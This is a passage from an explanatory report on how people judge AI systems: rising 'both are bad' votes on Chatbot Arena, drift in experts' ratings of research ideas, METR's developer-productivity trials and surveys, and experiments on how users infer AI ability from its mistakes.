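BothBad is 1 if the voter rejects both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models p has its own baseline, α_p (a fixed effect), which accounts for how good the two models are. "Months" is the number of months since May 1, 2023, x stands for optional details such as the language of the question, and ε is the part of the vote the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient of interest, β, is the average monthly change in the probability that a voter rejects both answers from the same pair.

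### More rejections, same favorites

The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. That is a fast rise, since voters rejected both answers in only 17.1 percent of votes on average. The interval allows for events that affect every vote in a given week, such as AI news. Without that allowance, it would be less than half as wide.

The table shows how the four kinds of vote changed each month, in percentage points. The last column covers only votes that picked a winner between models that clearly differed in strength.

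| Period | Both are bad | One answer wins | Tie | Stronger model's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to August 2024 | +1.71 | −1.62 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| January to August 2024 | +1.91 | −1.96 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The monthly rate is a poor guide to the total change. Fifteen months at 1.71 points would add up to almost 26 points, but the researchers' separate estimates for each month put the rise at 17.8 points by August 2024. The gap probably arises because 92 percent of the votes came in 2024 and the typical pair was on the site for only about two months. The long-term trend therefore combines many short, overlapping comparisons.

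A simpler check uses the fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. The pairs included some of the strongest of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, as well as pairs of small open models. A rise in all fourteen would be very unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent, but some shared a model and all were exposed to the same changes on the site.

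The additional rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed about as common as before. To find out whether voters also changed which model they preferred, Chen and colleagues gave each model a Bradley–Terry rating, which estimates its strength from its wins and losses against all opponents. The higher-rated model won about two-thirds of decisive votes. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, that share changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points, while the trend for rejections implies a rise of about 14 points. If voters had simply become careless, the higher-rated model's share should have fallen toward half.

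Thurstone's theory predicts this pattern, in which an absolute standard drifts while comparisons stay steady. However, the evidence for steady comparisons comes from 2024. During 2023, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Few people voted in those early months, on a small set of models, so the fall may not reflect voters in general. The figure also pools many pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

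A drifting standard can also affect a leaderboard even if voters' preferences stay the same. Arena's operators count a tie as half a win for each model, and Chen and colleagues treat "both are bad" votes the same way in their own ratings. Suppose 64 percent of votes pick a winner, and the stronger model wins two-thirds of those. Its rating would be about 75 points higher than its opponent's. If only 50 percent of votes picked a winner, the gap would shrink to about 58 points, even if the stronger model still won two-thirds of them. The ranking would stay the same, but the weaker model would appear to be catching up.

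### The same voters became harsher

Some of the rise could come from a changing mix of voters, for example if early visitors were enthusiasts who forgave a lot and later ones were skeptics. The public log has a scrambled identifier for each voter, derived from the network address the vote came from, so Chen and colleagues could compare the same voter's earlier and later votes.

They found 24,508 identifiers with votes spread over at least a month. These were 6 percent of all identifiers but accounted for 29 percent of the votes on frozen pairs. For a given identifier, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Controlling for the number of earlier votes lowers this estimate to 1.50, so part of the rise may come from people becoming more demanding as they practice judging answers.

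An even stricter test compared votes cast more than a month apart by the same identifier on the same pair. Rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, although this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes and its confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6.

Newcomers also became harsher. The chance that an identifier's first recorded vote was a rejection rose by 1.25 percentage points for each later month of arrival. In August 2024, a first vote on a given pair was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023. Newcomers had no practice on Arena, so their higher standard must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from using better assistants. The change could also mean that different kinds of people were joining, which is why the results for returning voters matter more.

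The identifiers track network addresses rather than individual people, which weakens these results. A university department might share one address, and a provider can reassign a home address to another household. Some of the change "within a voter" could therefore be one person replacing another, and a supposed newcomer might be a regular who has moved. Such mix-ups seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the new person at an address would have to be consistently harsher than the old one, but we cannot tell from the log how common they were.

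### No harsher vote after a strong model

The contrast effect described in the opening section might also work within minutes. A voter who has just read a brilliant answer might find the next one disappointing. Arena is a good place to test this because the site chooses which models a voter sees, so demanding voters cannot seek out strong models.

Chen and colleagues looked at the better model in each voter's previous comparison and found no sign of contrast. When that model's rating was 100 points higher, voters were 0.11 percentage points less likely to reject the next pair, a difference well within chance. When they compared each identifier with itself, the effect was −0.25 percentage points, which is statistically significant but in the opposite direction from contrast.

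They think this result fits Helson's adaptation level, which pools so much experience that one more encounter barely moves it. But the result only weakly supports a slow-moving standard, because the test may have missed a fast effect. A strong model sometimes gives a poor answer, and the voter's next question may be about something else. Listeners in the speech tests heard the same kind of sample repeatedly, which makes contrast much easier to produce.

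### Why the site's overall rejection rate hardly rose

Meanwhile, the models on Arena got much better. Their average rating rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024. The ratings use the chess scale, on which a model rated Δ points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), counting a tie as half a win. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. In August 2024, 80 percent of the answers came from models rated above every model available in May 2023.

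Although the models had improved so much, "both are bad" made up 20.6 percent of votes across all models on the site in August 2024, compared with 19.4 percent in May 2023. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, with people's standards rising as fast as the models improve.

Those two figures make the match look neater than it was. In between, the monthly share fell as low as 13.8 percent, and August 2024 had the highest share of any month. On August 7, a week before the data end, daily traffic jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500 comparisons, and rejections jumped too. Leaving out that final week lowers the trend for frozen pairs only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month, but the week probably raised the site's overall share for August. Better models did not eliminate rejections, but the data do not show that standards rose exactly as fast as quality.

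### Harder questions, altered models and a new interface

Voters may have rejected more answers for reasons other than a change in their standards, such as having begun to ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues first controlled for language, code, math and seven labels covering features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. This lowered the trend from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Also controlling for the length of the question and whether the conversation had several turns lowered it to 1.57. For easy questions in English with no follow-up, it was still 1.30.

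These controls depend on the accuracy of the labels, which Chen and colleagues could not check. An AI model assigned the labels from the text of each question, and the public log leaves out that text. LMArena's 2025 post *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the Llama model the site previously used for labeling found only 49 percent of the hard questions, as judged by the votes of four stronger models. If the labels in the study missed hard questions at a similar rate, some of the "easy" questions were hard, and the controls removed only part of the effect of difficulty.

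Chen and colleagues estimate that, under a common assumption, unrecorded features of the questions would need to be 36 times as closely related to the trend as the recorded features to explain all of it. This estimate depends on how much of the variation in votes a full description of the questions could explain. The recorded features explain about 2 percent. If a full description could explain 23 percent, unrecorded features would need to be only as closely related to the trend as the recorded ones. The best check would be to compare votes on identical questions. The closest available group, questions marked in the log as frequently repeated, had a similar trend of 1.61 points, but so few votes that the trend could be due to chance.

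Another possibility is that the models' answers got worse. A company can change a model's hidden instructions or limit the length of its answers without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for changes in answer length and found only 8 stable. The answers of llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by about 6 percent a month, while those of claude-3-opus shrank by about 3 percent. Changes in the questions could have caused some of this, because the check adjusted only for question length, whether the question was in English, and the opposing model.

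The table shows that rejections also rose in the groups where altered answers seem least likely. The first two columns of figures come from Chen and colleagues, and the last is the monthly rise divided by the average share.

| Votes included | Rise per month, in points | Average share of rejections | Rise as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Both models are dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
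| Both models have open weights | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Both models have stable answer lengths | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Both are dated versions with stable answer lengths | 0.97 | 10.8% | 9% |

Voters rejected the models in the bottom two rows less often to begin with, and their rejection rates rose by about the same proportion as in the other rows. Changes in how companies ran the models therefore look like a minor factor, unless they made the answers worse without changing their length. Comparing the absolute rises instead, which are smaller in the bottom two rows, would attribute up to 40 percent of the trend to altered answers.

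The website also changed. The code for the voting page is public, and its developers edited it 56 times during the study, including 11 major edits. Moving a button could change how often people click it. When Chen and colleagues measured the trend only within the periods between major edits, it was 2.61 points a month. Within the shorter periods between all 56 edits, it was 1.03 points a month. The estimate depends on how finely they divide the time, but it stays positive. The average jump at a major edit was also no larger than at 36 comparison dates, about 1.6 points up or down. The edit dates are when developers saved each change, which may differ from when it appeared on the site.

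A few very active voters do not explain the trend either. Without the most active 1 percent of identifiers, which accounted for 22 percent of the votes on frozen pairs, the trend was 1.65 points a month. None of these tests is decisive alone, but the trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, and statistically significant in all but the one on repeated questions.

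### Correcting one model's votes with the others'

Chen and colleagues examined Arena votes on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them. A company that watched only its own model's rejections might have concluded that the model was deteriorating.

The researchers then tested whether votes on other models could correct this mistake. For each of the 18 models, they

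1. set aside every pair that included the model;
2. used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much more often voters rejected both answers in each calendar month;
3. subtracted that monthly change from the votes on the model's own pairs;
4. measured the trend that was left.

Suppose voters rejected a model's pairs 15 percent of the time in January and 21 percent in May. If rejections of the other frozen pairs rose by 5 points, only 1 point of the model's 6-point rise is left to explain. Correcting for this shared rise reduced the average trend across the 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

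Because none of a model's own votes went into its correction, the result is good evidence that the models shared the drift, but it is not evidence that voters' standards caused it. If everyone had started asking harder questions, rejections would have risen for all the models together, and the correction would have removed that rise equally well. A company that wants to know whether its own model has got worse may not need to know the cause. The conclusion that people have become harder to please still depends on the tests of questions, answers and interface.

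### What made the voters harder to please?

Even if the voters did change, the log does not show why. Better models may have raised their expectations, but anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data equally well, because the average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line (its correlation with calendar time was .99). For example, voters may have read more about made-up citations, or started using chatbots for work where mistakes matter more.

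The arrival of a new top model could help separate these explanations, because quality jumps while time passes as usual, but the results are mixed. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared a month earlier. Many voters had presumably not yet used the new model, so this test could also have missed a gradual effect.

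It is also unclear whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters could have read more closely. They asked graduate students to judge a sample of Arena comparisons again, looking up facts and taking three to five minutes over each. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a much weaker Llama model 87 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the original voters, who sometimes overlooked factual errors.

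If Arena's voters had learned to check answers the way these students did, the stronger model's share of wins would probably have risen. It stayed flat in 2024, which slightly favors the explanation that voters' threshold rose. But voters who read more closely can also find faults in both answers and reject both, so the flat share doesn't settle the question.

Voters could also have changed when they choose to vote, and the log includes only people who voted. Someone who enjoyed picking winners in the first week may later vote only when annoyed, and their rejections would rise even if their opinion of the answers stayed the same.

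Arena's voters are also not typical chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. Such people see each improvement early, so their standards may rise faster than those of someone who uses one chatbot twice a month.

The findings also apply only to frozen models, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left out products that vendors change under the same name. Some of those products did get worse at certain tasks. The votes therefore can't show that bots in general aren't becoming less intelligent. A photo caption in *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, makes that broad claim and gives more demanding users as the explanation.

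### Arena after August 2024

Chen and colleagues' data end before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their study dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to respond, but Arena's staff have published some newer figures. In a conference talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) tracks how often voters chose "both are bad" in comparisons between the top 25 models. The share was 17 to 20 percent before reasoning models, dropped to about 12 percent after OpenAI released o1, and was about 9 percent in the latest data.

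For questions that looked like expert software work, the share fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less for creative writing than for math, and only a little in medicine, finance and law.

These figures cover different models at different times, so they do not establish that voters have stopped getting harsher. If a voter's threshold rises from 55 to 65 while the better answer improves from 50 to 80, the voter goes from rejecting both answers to accepting one, despite having become stricter. The newer figures show that the best models have improved by more than any rise in voters' standards. Gostev thinks expectations are still shifting, and describes the data as "the battle of the expectation versus the model performance". The questions have also become harder.

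Researchers could repeat the frozen-pair analysis on newer Arena data and fill some of its gaps. In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations from the previous three months, with their full text and the "both are bad" votes. Researchers could look for identical questions or check for themselves how hard each one was. However, three months is a short time to detect drift, and the interface changed partway through. After each vote, the new interface lets people ask a follow-up question and gives the winning answer to the next pair of models as context. About 70 percent of votes are still the first in a session, and those are the easiest to compare with older ones.

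Arena's published ratings would not show the drift, because they only measure models against one another. To compare scores across periods, the operators fix the rating of one old model, mixtral-8x7b, at 1,114. If voters started rejecting every model twice as often, Mixtral's rating would still be 1,114.

### An experiment on exposure

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether using better AI makes people judge answers more harshly. Researchers would randomly assign people to use either a strong or a weak AI system for similar tasks, then ask everyone to judge the same saved questions and pairs of answers. A difference between the groups could not then come from the passing months, the kind of people who visit Arena, or the questions and answers themselves.

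For each pair, participants would have to say which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. On Arena, a person who rejects both answers doesn't say which was less bad. Recording both judgments would show whether the people who used the strong system accept fewer answers but still prefer the same ones, as the 2024 votes suggest.

Some saved answers could contain known flaws, such as a wrong date. If people who had used the strong system found more of these flaws, closer reading would explain at least part of their harshness. If they found no more flaws but still accepted fewer answers, a higher threshold would be the better explanation. Repeating the test later would show whether the effect lasts. This matters because an afternoon with a good chatbot may change a person's standards much less than the fifteen months covered by the Arena votes.

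## Expert judgments checked against a control

Professionals judging work in their own field might hold a steadier standard than voters on Arena, which was open to anyone. Two studies checked such professionals against a control. In one, at Duke University, researchers rated the same idea twice without knowing it. In the other, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had programmers do some of their work without AI to check their beliefs about AI's help against measured times.

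### One research idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Of the participants, 21 were faculty members and the rest were postdocs, graduate students and research staff. In each wave, they rated six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, which came from a recent paper in their field by other researchers. An AI model had summarized the paper in the same format as the other ideas. The human idea was the control, and participants did not know that it would reappear in the second wave.

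Participants scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality, and separately on eight criteria such as originality, clarity and ease of implementation. Agreement between waves on the control's overall quality, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.586 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). A value of 1 would mean that every participant repeated their first score exactly, and a value near 0 would mean that first scores barely predicted second ones.

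Individual scores changed a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points in the changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently attributed to more than ordinary inconsistency. If a professor rated a proposal 4 in March and 8 in April, a funder still couldn't be confident that the professor had changed their mind. Some participants may also have recognized the control and tried to repeat their earlier score, in which case the true agreement is even lower.

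There is much less evidence that the scores moved in one direction. The control's score rose by an average of 0.44 points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero or slightly negative. Excluding one participant, whose score must have risen by about nine points, reduces the average to 0.31. Zhang and colleagues tried eight ways of handling outliers, and the rise was statistically significant in only one. With scores this variable, a study would need roughly 200 researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of 0.44 points. If the shift is real, these researchers became more lenient, unlike Arena's voters, who became harsher.

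The weight participants gave each criterion seemed steadier. Zhang and colleagues estimated these weights from how closely each criterion's scores tracked overall quality. Applicability and clarity had the largest weights, and none of the eight weights changed significantly between waves, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest change. Participants also applied some criteria inconsistently. Agreement between their two clarity scores for the control was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for originality.

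The researchers were inconsistent despite their expertise. These results leave open whether experts are more consistent than other people, because nobody without a research background rated the same ideas.

### Did the AI system's ideas improve?

Zhang and colleagues also used the control to check an apparent improvement in the AI system. The system had generated 100 ideas for each participant, and an AI evaluator picked six for the first wave using weights the researchers had chosen. The researchers then adjusted the evaluator to match the faculty members' first-wave ratings and had it pick six from the same 100 again. Participants rated the second set 0.29 points higher on average.

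Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in each participant's rating of the control from the change in that person's ratings of the AI ideas. Someone who rated both the AI ideas and the unchanged control one point higher would count as seeing no improvement. Many studies would have skipped this step and reported a better system.

| Ideas | Change between waves | Change after subtracting the control's |
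|---|---|---|
| Human-written control | +0.44 | – |
| All AI ideas | +0.29 | −0.16 |
| AI ideas picked in only one wave | +0.57 | +0.12 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adjusting the evaluator produced only a transient gain, but their data cannot support so firm a conclusion. The confidence interval for the corrected change of −0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes a real gain larger than the one they first saw. Much of this uncertainty comes from the control, because each participant rated only one control idea, once per wave.

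The correction also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that participants' standards for AI ideas moved as much as their standard for the control, a published idea they rated much higher. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both waves. Ideas picked in only one wave gained 0.57 points and all AI ideas together gained 0.29, so the ideas people rated twice must have barely changed on average. Subtracting the control's 0.44 points may therefore have removed some real improvement, though this calculation is rough. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13 points (interval −0.24 to 0.51).

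### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

The Duke researchers judged the quality of an idea, which has no correct score, whereas METR asked experts about something it could time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who worked on large, established software projects. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

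The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they couldn't save the easiest tasks for AI. When they could use it, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. They reported how long each task took, and METR used screen recordings to check whether they had followed the rules.

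METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result and offered to pay them for accuracy. The measured effect is the percentage change in average time when AI was allowed from when it was not, adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
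| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. But even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the 20 percent saving the developers believed they had made.

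The experts were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one.

To judge how much time AI saved, a developer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes by hand and takes 119 with AI. A developer who remembers the 119 minutes correctly but believes AI cut the time by 20 percent must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, an overestimate of about 49 minutes.

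The developers' ordinary work would not have corrected this mistake, because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. They may also have anchored on their original forecast, since their estimate afterward was close to it, but the trial did not test for that. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster than it is.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is now a historical result. Even then, Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. Their developers knew the code so well that AI was less useful to them, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The trial is more useful today as evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their work, although 16 people are too few to show how common that is.

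### The comparison that developers began to refuse

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced time per task by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

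Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR (2026) thinks the developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025. It considers its estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

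One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two of these tasks and eight ordinary ones that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a saving of 67 percent. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 10 percent.

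Lower pay, as well as higher expectations of AI, probably contributed to the reluctance. METR had cut the rate to $50 an hour, which makes an afternoon of slow work harder to accept. Developers using agents also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

Paying more might bring back some of the missing people and tasks, but it would not restore the comparison that was possible in 2025. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who feels that way may overestimate how long their work took before they used AI. They may also have become slower at working without it through lack of practice, in which case even a perfectly run trial would compare AI with a programmer whose unaided skills had declined.

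### What counts as the same work?

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

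The gap may come less from faulty memory than from which tasks people count. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand. Without AI, the researcher would never have built it, because it wasn't worth that much work.

METR (2026) expresses this as a pair of inequalities:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

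"Uplift" is the factor by which AI increases output. "Old tasks" are the ones a person would do without AI, and "new tasks" are the ones they choose to do with it. Suppose a programmer used to spend a 40-hour week fixing bugs. With AI, the same bugs take 32 hours, and the programmer spends the other 8 on a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Uplift on the old tasks is 40/32, or 1.25. Uplift on the new tasks is (40 + 80)/40, or 3. The increase in value lies somewhere between the two, but measuring time can't show where.

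METR also found reasons for doubt in the survey answers. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected, or overcorrected, for its result. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is far from representative.

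Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when the first trial was under way, AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. They were different people from the developers in the trial and did different work, so the trial does not show that they were wrong. But they were recalling a comparison with unaided work from a year earlier, and the developers had misjudged a similar comparison soon after doing their tasks.

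AI companies use such answers, gathered in staff surveys, to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to questions like these.

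One alternative is to compare a company's progress with its own past. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment that did this in autumn 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The earlier pace is on record, but METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration also depends on how fast the company would have moved without that assistance, which has to be estimated.

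METR has also tried comparing two AI models instead of comparing work with and without AI. In a pilot from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not withhold any, and nobody had to work without AI. However, the result measures only how much better the newer model is than the older one, not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

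## Experiments and surveys on inferring AI ability and trusting it

METR's developers misjudged how much AI had helped with work they had just finished. Users often have to guess how an AI will do on one task after seeing it do another, which is harder. If the tenant's chatbot adds up three months' rent incorrectly, the tenant may decide not to ask it about the break clause. That would be sensible if a paralegal had made the mistake, because a person who gets simple sums wrong is probably careless with contracts too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, find that people reason about AI in much the same way, even when doing so misleads them, and call this human projection.

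### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux start with a model of how people judge one another, based on the statistics behind standardized tests. A person's chance of success at a task, p(θ, δ), rises with the person's ability θ and falls with the task's difficulty δ. Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability because even weak performers usually pass, and passing a hard task is strong evidence of high ability because only strong performers often do.

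Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be able or weak. An able colleague passes 98 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak colleague passes 80 percent and 10 percent. If the colleague fails an easy task, the chance that they are able is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 percent, by Bayes' rule. The table shows what an observer should conclude from the result of a single task.

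| What the observer sees | Chance that the colleague is able | Chance of passing a new hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Fails an easy task | 9% | 15% |
| Fails a hard task | 31% | 25% |
| Passes an easy task | 55% | 38% |
| Passes a hard task | 86% | 53% |

If an AI takes the colleague's place and fails a fifth of all tasks, whether people find them easy or hard, its chance of passing the next hard task is 80 percent regardless of what the observer has just seen. An observer who sees it fail an easy task and reasons as in the table will put that chance at 15 percent, and will turn down an AI that does better on hard tasks than an able colleague.

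People may project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for the AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, the person assumes that an AI struggles with exactly the things people struggle with.

### Predicting answers to school mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They gave the problems to adults online and defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent right, and people got 67 percent. ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, and its success had no significant relationship with how hard people found a problem.

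In the main experiment, 222 participants made predictions about a randomly chosen person and 911 made predictions about ChatGPT. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved each one, with small payments for accuracy. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and participants predicting ChatGPT were told nothing about human test-takers.

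| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants therefore overrated ChatGPT on the easiest problems and underrated it on the hardest. As problems got harder, their predictions fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. They may still have judged difficulty for ChatGPT entirely by difficulty for people, but thought ChatGPT was better at math. Among participants predicting a person's performance, the most optimistic tenth made predictions that fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

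Participants also estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw its real answer to a different problem, and then estimated again. For the problems they saw, the regression implies that seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one, and that seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

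Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this a bias. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so it is reasonable for them to start by assuming that tasks they find hard are also hard for the AI. The assumption causes problems if they keep it after seeing evidence against it.

### Deciding which problems to hand over

In theory, a firm that fully projects will never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task. If the AI beats people at one kind, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability and expects it to beat them at the other kind too. If the AI does worse than people, the firm drops it altogether and then sees no results that could change its mind.

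Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 participants, using grade-school and high-school problems. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten new problems of each kind.

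About half the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest used a "black box", which the instructions did not describe in human terms. The table also shows the average number of correct answers that each final choice would produce.

| Final choice | Correct answers out of 20 | "Morgan" group | "Black box" group |
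|---|---|---|---|
| AI for high-school problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| People for everything, or AI for grade-school problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

The human-like presentation more than doubled the share of people who used the AI for everything, but this was only about 20 people compared with 9. The mistake also had a small effect, losing people about one correct answer in 20. It would matter more if the AI were much worse than people at the easy tasks.

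In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer also chose to use the AI for every problem when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which problems people found hard, so for the second sample the researchers labeled the two kinds of problem by school level. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the first results, and the second sample is a small test of it.

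The experiment also changed several things at once. The words "black box" may have made people more cautious about the AI in general, and participants in the black-box group expected less of it and gave it fewer practice problems. However, the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. By the end, participants' estimates of the black box's success on one kind of problem were unrelated to their estimates for the other, as would be expected if people had stopped projecting.

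### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it makes a mistake, it gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have misheard the question as one about installing a car seat.

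Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same thing and received different wrong answers. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one mistake than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the stranger ones.

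The stranger mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75 percent more. At the end, the parents chose between links to the chatbot and to a list of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 percent of the second (about 6) used it.

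Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange mistakes were no more informative than other mistakes, because Dewey measures similarity differently from a person and most of its answers are very useful. But a strange mistake could still be a worse sign for Dewey's later answers than an equally useless ordinary one, for example if it means that Dewey matches questions badly across a whole topic. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that strange mistakes lower trust than that parents were wrong to trust Dewey less after seeing them.

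### Generalizing from one answer to the next

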